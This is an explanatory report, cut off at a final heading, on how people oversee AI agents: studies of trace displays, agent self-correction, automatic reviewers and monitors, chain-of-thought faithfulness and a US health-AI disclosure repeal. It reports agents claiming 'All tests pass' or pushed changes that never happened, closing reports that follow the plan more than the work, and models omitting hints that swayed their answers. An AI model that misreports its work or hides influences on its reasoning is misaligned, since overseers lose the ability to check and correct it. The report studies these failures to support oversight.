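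The study used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system whose agent can browse the web, run code and save files. Its users see a plan, a written entry for each action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots. All the participants worked for a large technology firm and had some experience with agents.

### Pizza, tuna and aquarium tickets

In the first study, 12 people each ran three tasks at the same time. They could edit the agent's plan, take over the browser and try again if something went wrong.

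| Task | Completed attempts | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Put a Hawaiian pizza in a restaurant's online cart | 9 | 1 |
| List every tuna starter on a recipe site | 10 | 5 |
| Work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes | 12 | 10 |

In the failed pizza order, the participant had also asked for garlic puffs and fries. The participant read in the log that three items had been added and believed it, but the cart held only two.

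The agent's mistakes in the aquarium task were harder to see. For six participants, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Only three of them noticed, and none of those three found the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family didn't live in Washington state, whose residents pay different prices. Two participants learned of this, one because the agent asked about it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

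Many participants looked mainly at the final result and opened the trace only if something seemed odd. They could easily miss an estimated price this way, because the agent can do the rest of the calculation correctly and reach a believable total. Others saw a warning sign and carried on, including one who noticed that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website but decided to trust it anyway.

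### Three shorter displays

Participants complained that the trace was long and repetitive, so the researchers made three kinds of summary by hand for a second study. The flowchart showed the agent's main actions as linked boxes. The citation display was a short written justification with clickable phrases. The specification listed the requirements for a correct answer, each ticked or unticked, followed by the agent's assumptions. All three linked to marked-up screenshots, and the full trace stayed available.

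Twelve people, eight of whom had been in the first study, judged finished answers to web research questions. They saw two wrong answers and one right one with each display.

| Display | Correct judgements of wrong answers | Correct judgements of right answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 (39%) | 11 of 12 | 391 seconds |
| Citations | 12 of 23 (52%) | 10 of 12 | 390 seconds |
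| Specification | 15 of 23 (65%) | 12 of 12 | 525 seconds |

People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. One wrote that the steps seemed logical, "so I would believe it is correct". A flowchart encourages this reasoning because it shows the order of the steps, but many of the agent's mistakes happened within a step. In the tuna task, for example, the agent's usual mistake was not scrolling down to the site's starters section. A box labelled "find the tuna starters" would look the same whether or not the agent had scrolled. A specification lets the reader check whether the list is complete and see what the agent failed to find.

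The ranking is weak evidence, though, because each display came with different questions. The wrong answers shown with the flowchart may have been harder to spot. The specification also took more than two minutes longer, and some participants found it confusing without an account of what the agent had done. Participants went back to the full trace eight times with the specification, four times with the flowchart and twice with the citations.

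Other evidence suggests that a diagram of the process can help. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Review to Reuse*, gave 20 regular users of agents an interactive graph of a finished run. The users understood the run better and found more errors with the graph than without it. They succeeded mainly when they cross-checked several sources of evidence, such as the graph and the output. The graph seems to have helped by getting people to examine the process at all, whereas Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues compared the flowchart with other summaries that also did this.

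### Faster, but no more errors caught

For the third study, the researchers built the specification into the full trace. Users could click on a requirement or an assumption to go to the passage or screenshot behind it. A green tick marked a requirement as met, a yellow question mark as unknown and a red cross as contradicted.

Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with this interface and four with the ordinary trace. Half the answers in each set were wrong.

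| Measure | Ordinary trace | New interface | Hedges' g (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time, all answers | 233 seconds | 221 seconds | −0.29 (−1.95 to 1.26) |
| Time, when people caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence from 1 to 7, when people missed an error | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

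Hedges' g expresses a difference between two averages in standard deviations, so that researchers can compare effects on seconds with effects on ratings. For two separate sets of measurements, it is

g = [1 − 3 / (4·df − 1)] · (M₁ − M₂) / s

Here M₁ and M₂ are the two averages, s is their pooled standard deviation, and df is the number of measurements minus two. The first factor slightly shrinks the result, because small samples tend to exaggerate effects. When people caught an error, the new interface saved 41 seconds, and the standard deviation was about 62 seconds. Dividing the time saved by the standard deviation gives 0.67, which the correction reduces to 0.65. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

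The published averages also imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. Accuracy improved with the new interface only because people accepted every right answer, whereas they rejected two with the ordinary trace.

The rise in confidence is a more serious problem than the lack of improvement in accuracy, because people are probably less likely to recheck a wrong answer before acting on it if they feel sure it is right. The green ticks may have contributed to this confidence, because the researchers ticked a requirement whenever the agent's trace recorded it as met, even if it wasn't.

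A study of 12 people can show that a kind of failure happens, such as approving a wrong answer because the plan looks sensible, but it is too small to show how common the failure is or to rule out a useful improvement. Reliably detecting a ten-point rise in errors caught would again take more than 350 judgements of wrong answers with each display, and this study had 24. Even the time saving could be due to chance, since its interval includes zero. The interval for the difference in confidence only just excludes zero, and it was calculated as if each person's judgements were independent, which probably makes it too narrow.

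The study may also have made the ordinary trace look better than it would in daily use. Participants could search the web, and many did the task themselves. Several said they wouldn't make that effort in everyday life.

### Developers looking for a known fault

Studies of coding agents have found larger benefits. *AgentStepper* (Hutter and Pradel, 2026) presents a debugger for people who develop such agents. It shows a run as two parallel conversations, one between the agent's program and the language model and one between the program and its tools. Each event gets a one-sentence summary, and a separate panel shows how the files changed after each step.

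Six students and six doctoral candidates in computer science took part. Half used the debugger and half read the raw logs.

| | Raw logs | AgentStepper |
|---|---|---|
| Score on 14 questions about what an agent did | 64% | 67% |
| Bugs found in the agent's program | 2 of 12 attempts | 6 of 10 attempts |
| Frustration, from 1 to 7 | 5.4 | 2.4 |

The debugger barely improved people's general understanding of a run, but it seems to have helped them find a particular fault. One of the two bugs stopped the agent's edits from reaching the code, even though the editing tool reported success. People using the debugger could see that the file hadn't changed, despite the successful edit shown in the log. The pizza order failed in much the same way, and showing the contents of the cart beside the log entry might have exposed the mistake.

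For each bug, one of the six people using the logs found it, compared with three of the five using the debugger. Hutter and Pradel call these differences statistically significant, but Fisher's exact test, which suits such small counts, gives a p-value of about 0.24 for each.

Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *From Watching to Steering*, tested a similar tool called VibeTrace. It draws a coding agent's run as a branching path of actions, with failed actions in red and larger symbols for actions that took longer. Twenty people with experience of coding agents answered ten multiple-choice questions about real runs, five with VibeTrace and five with the agent's ordinary log. They got 95% right and took 44 seconds per question with VibeTrace, compared with 76% and 100 seconds with the log.

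This is the clearest benefit in any of these studies, but the task was also the easiest. Each question told participants what to look for and offered a set of possible answers, whereas Magentic-UI's users had to decide whether anything was wrong at all.

Coding agents also tend to fail more visibly than browsing agents. One VibeTrace user asked an agent to compare two design techniques and saw three failed steps marked in red. The first failed because the search tool hit its usage limit, but this did no harm, since later searches worked. The other two failed because the agent had no permission to write files. When a browsing agent guesses the price of a child's ticket, no step fails, so nothing would turn red.

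The people who gained most were therefore technically trained and already knew what they were looking for. Yan and colleagues' eight expert users also looked for specific information when they had a free choice. They typically started from the conversation, found the relevant part of the run and opened its details, without trying to follow the whole history.

### When an agent corrects itself

Agents correct many of their mistakes without help, so people don't need to find every one. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) collected 1,259 records of agents working on websites and in desktop programs, and identified 1,403 errors, 725 of which the agents corrected themselves. One agent looking for a flight typed the departure airport into the browser's address bar, noticed a step later and reopened the airline's site.

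Agents corrected 55% of errors in the desktop set and 33% in the web set. The two sets also used different models and software, so the web may not be the reason for the lower figure. Recovery was usually quick, taking a median of two steps in the desktop set and three in the web set, although one took 78.

The agent eventually corrects about 55 of every 100 desktop errors, so a supervisor who interrupted at every error would do so unnecessarily more than half the time. That is a reason to wait briefly. Waiting longer is harder to justify, because at least half of these corrections happen within two steps. If an error is still there after two steps, the chance that the agent will correct it has fallen from 55% to 38% or less.

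Waiting makes sense only if the next few steps can do no lasting harm. Duan and colleagues recorded whether the agent removed the error, but an error may have done harm before the agent removed it.

Correcting some errors is also not enough, because one remaining error can spoil the result. Agents completed 60% of the tasks in which they corrected every error, but only 18% of those in which they corrected some, about the same as when they corrected none (21%). Some of this gap may exist because agents both correct their errors and succeed more often on easy tasks.

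Software could help by predicting which errors an agent won't correct. The researchers' own method flagged between 59% and 75% of these errors, depending on the model, and about 70% of its flags were right. The method starts from the moment an error occurs, so something else has to detect the error first. *Sentry* (2026) describes an automatic monitor that decides when to intervene during a run. Its decisions matched human judgement in 86% of 200 stretches of activity, but many of those stretches were chosen because the monitor had raised an alarm, so the figure doesn't show how often the monitor would interrupt ordinary work.

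Better models will probably need less help with errors of this kind. On tasks where all the desktop models made mistakes, Claude Sonnet 4.5 corrected 64% of its errors, compared with 44% for the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both are now old models. In about three quarters of all recoveries, the agent visibly recognised that something was wrong. People may increasingly be left with errors that the agent shows no sign of noticing, like the estimated ticket price, which are the kind Magentic-UI's users missed.

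When a person steps in, the effort it takes depends on how much work they have to throw away. VibeTrace lets users return to an earlier step and continue from there in a new branch. One user's agent had built a meal-planning app in a style he disliked. He went back to just before the building began, told the agent to agree on the design with him first, and kept the planning already done.

### Enough detail to show the error

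The record often contains evidence of a mistake. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that 72% of failed runs contained something that contradicted the error before the run failed. In 88% of those runs, or about 63% of all failed runs, no agent acted on it. An AI model did the labelling, so the percentages are approximate.

Finding the clue to an agent's mistake can take a lot of reading. In research that Hutter and Pradel cite, even the agent with the shortest records averaged 23,000 tokens per run, which takes more than an hour to read. Much of that text repeats what came before, so AgentStepper's one-sentence summaries describe only what has changed since the previous event.

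A summary is quicker to read than the full trace but can leave out the mistake. In the aquarium example, the family needed to know that the child's price was an estimate, and a summary such as "found the prices and calculated the saving" omits this. Including every such detail soon makes the summary as long as the trace.

When participants in the second browsing study ranked the three summaries and the full trace, they put the trace last for general preference but first for checking an answer.

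*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* notes that the step a person picks as the decisive mistake often comes after a false belief first entered the agent's plan or notes. Some agents that got stuck made a new plan but kept the false belief, and so got stuck again in a different way. A reader who examines only the step that failed may fix that step without correcting the belief that caused the failure.

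### Requirements, assumptions and automatic reviewers

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues respond to this conflict by keeping all the detail and making it easier to navigate. The list of requirements serves as an index, so a user who wants to check the price of the child's ticket can go straight to the evidence for it. Their third study suggests that this saves time but doesn't help people catch more errors.

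*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) found a better result in legal work. Reviewers checked court filings against a list of legal requirements, with and without an AI assistant that cited the relevant passages. The assistant raised their accuracy by 5.3 percentage points and cut the time they spent on each requirement by more than a quarter. Any rise in their confidence was modest and in line with the rise in accuracy.

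The task suits this approach unusually well because the law sets the requirements in advance and the evidence is in the documents. Users of a browsing agent, by contrast, often discover what they want as they go. Several of Magentic-UI's users added dishes to their order after seeing the menu, and others accepted an answer they knew was incomplete. One got five of the six tuna recipes and thought that was "probably good enough".

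Listing the agent's assumptions partly solves this problem by showing users the choices they didn't know they were leaving to the agent. Magentic-UI assumed that visitors to one Seattle museum were Washington residents and that visitors to the aquarium were not. The museum listed all its prices on one page, while the aquarium's website required residents to tick a box, so the agent seems to have taken the easier route each time. A line such as "assumes you live outside Washington" takes a second to read and lets the user correct the assumption.

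Participants liked these lists of assumptions, and some used them to find errors. But a list can include only what a person or program has recognised as an assumption. The researchers wrote their lists by hand, whereas a working product would have to generate them automatically and would sometimes leave out the important assumption. Two participants sensibly became suspicious when a list was short or empty. Asking users about every choice during the run would avoid the problem but interrupt them constantly.

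An automatic reviewer can read the whole record when a person can't. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes one that writes its criteria from the task before it sees the run, so it can't tailor them to what the agent did. It then picks out the most relevant screenshots for each criterion and gives the evidence priority over the agent's claims. A separate check looks for things the agent did that the user never requested, such as adding a warranty.

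The researchers had people judge whether the agent had succeeded in 106 browsing runs, before and after seeing this reviewer's report. People changed about 17% of these judgements, nearly all from success to failure, after the report identified a problem they had missed. The redesigned trace didn't provide this kind of help.

The reviewer is strict. In two sets of runs, it passed only 1% and 8% of the runs that people considered failures, but it also rejected almost a third of those they considered successes. Some of that disagreement is over what counts as success, since the reviewer agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other. Checking a false alarm takes a user a few minutes, which may be worth it to catch a wrong booking.

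Other automatic reviewers overlook errors when the answer is correct, as do people who look only at the result. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) describes a run in which the agent gave the right title for an essay but falsely claimed to have verified all the evidence. Many of the AI judges reported no errors, apparently because the answer was correct. A user who relied on such a judge would not find out when an agent had been right by luck and might be wrong next time.

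People may also defer to an automatic reviewer as readily as they defer to an agent. Rosset and colleagues' annotators shifted their judgments towards the reviewer's verdict, but the experiment doesn't show whether each annotator checked the screenshots or took the reviewer's word. Planting some false reports among the true ones, much as Anthropic planted a dangerous command among its approval requests, would help distinguish checking from deference.

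## Does the disclosed account match what the system did?

Searching a long record for mistakes takes so much work that people often rely on an AI system's own account of its work, such as a rationale, its reasoning text or a closing report. Faithfulness is the degree to which such an account matches the process that produced the output.

Suppose a shopper pastes a car listing into a chatbot, which calls the asking price reasonable. He starts a new conversation, pastes in the same listing and adds that his brother-in-law, a mechanic, thinks the car is overpriced. The chatbot now answers "overpriced" and gives the high mileage as its reason. The mileage was the same the first time, so the brother-in-law's opinion probably changed the answer, but the explanation leaves it out. The shopper may then mistake the chatbot's answer for independent support for his brother-in-law's opinion.

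Faithfulness is different from truth. The chatbot's reason is unfaithful even if the mileage is high. An explanation can also be faithful but false, for example if the chatbot misread 90,000 miles as 190,000 and based its answer on that.

### Planting a hint

Researchers test faithfulness by asking a model many questions, first without and then with a hint that points to a particular answer. When the model switches to the hinted answer, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint.

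The best-known early result comes from *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2025 Anthropic study of two reasoning models, which write a chain of thought (text produced while working towards an answer) before they reply. The researchers added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), which reuses this design, reports that in the 2025 study Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of the cases where it had influenced the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Unfaithful chains of thought tended to be longer than faithful ones, so readers can't assume that a long account is complete. When further training led a model to exploit hints more often, it still mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

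Young tested 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on 498 questions, using six hints that each pointed to a wrong answer. Five of the hints added text to the question, and these changed the model's answer to the hinted one about a third of the time, in 10,276 cases. Another language model judged that the chain of thought acknowledged relying on the hint in 7,161 of those cases, or 69.7%. The rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models, and larger models were not reliably more likely to acknowledge the hint.

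| What the hint claimed | Cases where it changed the answer | Hint acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| A data label lists this as the correct answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% |

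Models least often acknowledged the first two hints, which most resemble what people tell chatbots. Many users mention what an expert thinks or what the chatbot told them earlier, while few quote a stolen answer key.

These percentages depend heavily on what counts as acknowledging a hint. A second method, which accepted any recognisable mention before passing unclear cases to other models, put the rate for the professor hint at 97.3%. So the models usually mentioned the professor, but often without presenting the professor's opinion as a reason for their answer. For DeepSeek-R1, Young's main method gave 74.8%, almost twice Anthropic's figure. Young suggests that more explicit hints, more lenient judging and possible changes to the model since Anthropic's test explain the difference.

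A model may also leave a hint that helped it out of its explanation. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles and acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Someone reading its correct solutions would probably have overestimated its ability to solve such puzzles without hints.

### Other tests

Researchers can change the written reasoning instead of the question. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) describes experiments by Lanham and colleagues that cut a chain of thought short or inserted errors into it. Models could still reach the right answer, which suggests the answer did not depend entirely on the written steps.

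Models also give unfaithful reasons when nobody has planted a hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for contradictions in models' answers to standard test questions. For example, a model might answer "yes" both to whether river A is longer than river B and to whether B is longer than A, with a different argument each time. At least one of those arguments can't be the real reason for its answer. The study found that reasoning models were generally more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

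All these tests can catch an unfaithful account more easily than they can confirm a faithful one. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* cites Parcalabescu and Frank's criticism that such tests can be seen as measuring whether a model's outputs are consistent with each other, rather than how the model works inside. A chain of thought that mentions the professor has passed one test, but it may omit another influence that nobody tested.

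### Models that need fewer written steps

Written reasoning is most informative when a model can't solve a problem without it, because the text must then contain at least some of the work. Newer models can solve much harder problems without writing anything down.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, tests models before their release. In maths tests without written working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems estimated to take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best was problems estimated to take such a student about six minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tests.

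Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) at the institute report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let people oversee AI agents are weakening, some faster than expected. Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI identify one likely cause in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* Models that predict text better after their initial training also reason better without a chain of thought, and some changes in model design have the same effect. Wang and colleagues call their measures imperfect but expect chains of thought to become a weaker guide to behaviour as models become more capable.

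According to *AI models are becoming unknowable* (Mills, 2026), OpenAI says that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models did and that this was not intentional. Users may therefore already have less reasoning to read.

These results make models' written reasoning harder to interpret, though they don't show that it has become less accurate. If a model's reasoning on a tax question doesn't mention an allowance, the reader can't tell whether the model left the allowance out of its calculation or included it without writing it down. A tidy list of steps also doesn't show that the model needed them. The steps may still be worth reading as an argument for the answer, and the reader can judge that argument on its merits.

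### Summaries in place of the reasoning

Many users never see the chain of thought. Anthropic states in its developer documentation that the visible text is a summary, "never the raw chain of thought", and developers can choose not to receive even the summary. Anthropic returns the full reasoning only in encrypted form.

OpenAI has a similar policy. Its developer guide *Reasoning models* describes the reasoning as internal, and *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains that the full text is available from the company's open-weight gpt-oss models but not from the models it hosts. Developers can request summaries from hosted models, whose level of detail depends on the model. These requests don't always work, as a developer reported in JD42's forum thread *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27*.

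Anthropic and OpenAI have given commercial or security reasons for withholding their models' full reasoning. On its *adaptive thinking* page, Anthropic says it provides summaries to prevent misuse. Its help pages explain that others could train their own models on the full reasoning without permission, and that those models might gain Claude's abilities without its safeguards. OpenAI cited competitive advantage as one reason when it introduced its first reasoning models in 2024. In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, Willison interpreted this as a wish to stop rivals from training on OpenAI's work, and objected that developers would lose key details of how a model had handled their prompts.

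The companies' reasons are plausible, but a summary can omit information that the chain of thought included. Suppose a chain of thought mentions an important influence 70% of the time, and the summary keeps 80% of those mentions. The reader learns of the influence only 56% of the time. Anthropic states that its summaries preserve the key ideas, but a passing reference to the brother-in-law may not look like a key idea even if it decided the answer. Developers who use Claude can at least tell that text is missing, because Anthropic charges for the full reasoning, so the bill covers more text than they can see.

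In Young's study, someone who read only a model's final answer would usually not learn about the hint. A keyword search found references to the hint in about 87.5% of chains of thought but only 28.6% of final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. These figures are approximate because the keyword search was cruder than Young's main method. Young interprets the gap as models suppressing what they had recognised. A simpler explanation is that final answers to multiple-choice questions tend to be short and leave out most of the reasoning.

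### What agents plan and what they report

Because software records an AI agent's actions, researchers can compare them with the agent's plan and closing report.

In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) compared agents' plans and closing reports with their actions in 5,851 sessions from SWE-chat, a collection of real coding sessions in which users often corrected the agent's work. On average, agents never carried out 27.7% of their planned steps, and their closing reports mentioned only 9.4% of their actions.

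The second figure sounds worse than it is. A typical session had 59 actions and a report with four claims, and the method matched each claim to at most one action, so even a completely honest report could typically be matched to no more than about 7% of the actions. Readers also wouldn't want a report that listed every file the agent had opened.

An agent may have a good reason to abandon part of its plan, such as finding something in the code that makes a step unnecessary. When agents departed further from their plans, developers were no more likely to change or remove their code later.

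A more important question is whether the report describes the plan or the work. To find out, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich reduced the plan, the log and the report to sequences of six action types, such as reading, writing and running commands. They then calculated two scores:

divergence = 1 − LCS(plan, log) / |plan|

repair = [LCS(report, plan) − LCS(report, log)] / |report|

LCS is the length of the longest series of actions that appears in both sequences in the same order, and vertical bars mean the length of a sequence. Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests, but never runs the tests. Its divergence is 1 − 2/3, or one third, close to the study's average of 0.36. If its report lists all three steps as done, the repair score is (3 − 2)/3, also one third. A positive score means the report is closer to the plan than to the log.

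The report resembled the plan more than the work (a positive repair score) in 38.7% of the 2,327 sessions that had all three records, and the median score was zero. The further an agent departed from its plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan instead of the work (a rank correlation of 0.55).

Part of this relationship comes from how the scores are calculated. If the log contains every planned step in order, anything the report shares with the plan is also in the log, so the repair score can't be positive. The highest possible score rises as more of the plan goes undone. The sessions with the most divergence are better evidence because their scores could have been positive or negative, and the typical report there was still closer to the plan than to the log.

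An agent's report can mislead a developer about what the agent did. One agent reported "All tests pass" when it had searched the test files but never run a test. Another reported that it had pushed its changes to the shared copy of the code, but the log showed only a check of which files had changed. Other claims, including one about posting a review comment, matched the log.

The study doesn't establish how common false claims are. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used a language model to judge the claims that simple rules couldn't match to the log, then checked 99 of its verdicts by hand. The model had accepted 67% of the claims, but they accepted only 36%, so they drew no conclusion from the model's overall figure. Most of the sessions also came from one product, Claude Code, and other agents may write different reports.

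### Wrong reasons for right answers

An incorrect explanation might do harm even when the advice is right, because people may learn from it. *Don't Be Fooled* (Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, 2025) tested this by asking 160 Americans to identify buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. They classified 12 buildings, most with help from GPT-4o, and then six without it. The researchers chose only cases in which the AI's advice was right. They gave one group explanations that matched the correct style and another explanations that described features of a different style.

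| Help with the first 12 buildings | Right on those 12 | Right on six more, alone | Score for describing the styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 51.3% | 57.2% |
| Advice only | 87.9% | 65.4% | 62.4% |
| Advice with right explanations | 92.5% | 72.5% | 60.0% |
| Advice with wrong explanations | 86.0% | 63.3% | 54.6% |

The results give only limited support to the paper's conclusion that wrong explanations impaired people's later ability to do the task. After the AI help ended, people who had seen wrong explanations scored nine points lower than those who had seen right ones, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = .085). The group that had seen wrong explanations scored only two points lower than people who had seen no explanations, and 12 points higher than people who had worked without AI. Presumably they learned something from seeing the right label on each building,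 even though the explanations were wrong.

Two other differences were statistically significant. While the AI was helping, people given wrong explanations answered correctly less often than people given correct ones. Since the advice was always correct, they must have rejected it more often. Afterwards, they described the three styles less accurately than people who had seen only the advice. Wrong explanations may therefore harm people's understanding of a subject more than their immediate performance, though six buildings per person is a short test of what they had learned.

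The researchers deliberately made the explanations wrong, so the experiment tests false reasons rather than unfaithful ones. It is still relevant to faithfulness, because a model whose explanation doesn't match how it reached its answer can easily give a right answer with a false reason.

### Checking the claims directly

An unfaithful rationale can still be useful if the reader can check whether its claims are true, as Fok's argument about verification implies. For example, a mathematical proof is valid if every step follows, even if the model found the result another way and wrote the proof afterwards.

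Users can check many of an agent's claims. A developer who reads "All tests pass", for example, can run the tests. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest that software should link each claim about an action to the recorded step, and each claim about a result to the step that verified it. The software would mark any claim about a result that no step had verified. If the agent had only searched the test files, the developer would see a warning beside "All tests pass".

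This reply works less well when readers can check the facts in a rationale but not whether those facts support the answer, as with the lopsided mole. Spitzer and colleagues' wrong explanations described features that were visible in the pictures, so participants needed to know the architectural styles to catch the mistake, and looking more closely at the building would not have helped. They could click a button to read a description of each style, but they had to suspect a problem first or be willing to check every time.

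Checking the claims in a rationale also doesn't reveal what the rationale leaves out. The shopper can confirm the car's mileage without learning that his brother-in-law's opinion changed the chatbot's verdict. He would need to know that to decide how much weight to give the chatbot's agreement.

Some people need to know how the system reached its answer, not only whether the answer is defensible. Suppose a bank's AI system rejects a loan application and gives low income as the reason, but would have approved the same application from a different postcode. The applicant's payslips confirm the low income but don't reveal that the postcode affected the decision. The applicant may spend a year trying to earn more when the postcode was the obstacle, and a manager who reads the same reason will wrongly predict how the system will treat other people with low incomes.

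In such cases, someone has to test the system instead of the rationale, by changing one input and seeing whether the answer changes. The shopper can do this by starting several new conversations, half with the brother-in-law's opinion and half without. He needs more than one of each because a chatbot's answers can vary by chance. The bank can rerun the application with a different postcode. The applicant usually can't, so depends on the bank to run the test and report the result.

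## Should disclosure be required by law?

The loan applicant can't test the bank's system, and the bank has little reason to volunteer that a postcode affected its decision. A law could require the bank to disclose this. Disclosure laws can serve at least four purposes, each for a different reader.

| Purpose | Example of a reader | What the reader needs to know | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making a decision | A doctor who sees a risk score | Whether to believe this score for this patient | Within minutes |
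| Choosing a system | A hospital's purchasing committee | How well the tool works for patients like theirs | Before buying, and after updates |
| Contesting a decision | A rejected borrower | What led to the refusal | Afterwards |
| Investigating an incident | A regulator | What the system did, and in what order | Possibly months later |

A document that doesn't help one of these readers can still be useful to another. This matters for judging a recent American decision to repeal a disclosure rule, partly on the grounds that doctors rarely used the disclosed information.

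### Thirty-one items about each tool

The rule concerned electronic health record software. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), a federal agency, certifies this software. Certification is voluntary, but nearly all non-federal acute care hospitals in the United States use certified products, as the California Department of Justice (2026) points out in a letter opposing the repeal.

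Starting in January 2025, a 2024 rule called HTI-1 required certified software that came with a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, to include a model card with 31 items of information. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a commentary on the repeal, lists what the items covered: who built and paid for the tool, its intended use and patients, its known risks and limits, its training data, how well it performed in testing, and how the developer would maintain and monitor it. Tools classed as evidence-based rather than predictive needed only 13 items, according to ONC's *9 Key Functionalities and Requirements of the New (b)(11) DSI Criterion* (2024).

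Developers had to complete the card for any predictive tool they supplied with their certified product, even if another company had made the tool, as ONC's *Decision Support Interventions* explains. They did not have to do so for tools a hospital built itself or bought elsewhere.

The cards were inside the software, so patients could not read them directly. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), from a health technology association, describes a limited group of users who could read, write and revise entries. For the public, developers had to publish only information about how they managed their tools' risks.

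### The repeal

In December 2025, ONC proposed a new rule, HTI-5, that would end the model card requirement and remove 34 of the certification programme's 60 criteria. California's letter lists the agency's four reasons for dropping the cards:

- Most clinicians lacked the time or technical background to use them.
- The expected savings and benefits had not appeared.
- Other technology companies selling similar AI systems did not have to provide them.
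- Removing the requirement would encourage innovation.

ONC published the final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), on 28 October 2026. It was much narrower than the proposal. Pennic (2026) reports in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* that it removed 14 criteria, revised seven and left 39 intact. But it still ended the model card requirement and developers' duty to manage the risks of their predictive tools. Both end on 28 December 2026, according to Nonalgorithmic.

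Nonalgorithmic also summarises the agency's final reasons, which were that clinicians rarely opened the cards during care, that the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and a federal rule against discrimination.

The government estimates that HTI-5 will save $1.55 billion, the present value of saving $108.1 million a year indefinitely. Because this estimate covers the whole rule, it doesn't show how much the model cards cost or whether a shorter card would have saved most of the money.

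### How often people opened the cards

The proposal cited no count of how often people opened the cards. It said there was "no publicly available evidence" that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had used even one item. Hospital staff may have used them without researchers publishing evidence of it.

The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA, 2026) asked how ONC had searched for evidence and monitored the requirement. It also objected that the cards had hardly been tried. Developers had until the end of 2024 to add them, and the proposal appeared on 29 December 2025. One year is very little time to run and publish a study, so a lack of published evidence was likely whether or not people used the cards.

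ONC's claim about clinicians is still plausible. AMIA concedes that physicians "may not always access the information", and people in other settings seldom open sources or explanations.

Even a reliable count could mislead, because a card may have few readers and still affect many patients. Suppose a hospital has 2,000 clinicians, and only the three on its purchasing committee read a tool's card. They see that nobody has tested the tool on children and decide not to use it in the children's wards. Fewer than 0.2% of the clinicians opened the card, but it affected the care of every child in those wards. A useful count would record who opened each card and whether they were choosing a tool or treating a patient.

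### The case for keeping the cards

AMIA describes transparency as generally intended to help health systems evaluate AI tools, rather than to help individual clinicians at the bedside, and reports that health systems already request model cards from vendors. Nonalgorithmic adds that a hospital can compare a tool's later performance with its model card.

California's best evidence comes from an inquiry its attorney general opened in 2022 into hospitals' use of commercial algorithms. Many hospitals said they relied on the vendor's assurance that a tool was ethical and unbiased. They generally knew little about how vendors had built the models, because vendors treated important details as trade secrets. This suggests that buyers could not always get the information by asking. However, the letter doesn't say how many hospitals reported this, or whether the new cards had solved the problem by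 2025.

The surveys that opponents of the repeal cite are weaker evidence, because people often say they want information that they later don't read. AMIA cites one in which 78% of physicians said clear explanations of AI decisions would be useful, and 72% said the same of performance data. California cites another, by the Coalition for Health AI, in which about 90% of more than 150 respondents rated AI transparency as important.

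The coalition also introduced its own model cards in 36 health systems. That is better evidence of demand than a survey, since using a card takes more effort than answering questions. But it shows that some hospitals can get cards without a federal requirement.

AMIA's physician members also said they would not trust an AI tool unless they at least had the chance to see how its developer had trained it. A card could therefore affect people who never open it. If it only reassures them, the benefit is doubtful, because a tool with a complete card can still perform badly.

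The cards could also omit a serious fault. California describes a widely used algorithm that was meant to identify patients who needed extra care but predicted their healthcare costs instead. Black patients often had less access to care, so their care cost less than that of equally ill white patients, and the algorithm underestimated their needs. A hospital might have asked about this if the card had described the algorithm as one that "predicts future costs", but probably not if the description was only "identifies high-risk patients".

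Developers wrote the cards themselves, which is another reason for caution. California mentions a healthcare AI company that reached a settlement with Texas over allegedly false claims about its products. Hospitals need a way to check a card's claims, such as testing the tool on their own past patients' records before using it.

### Who pays when the duty ends

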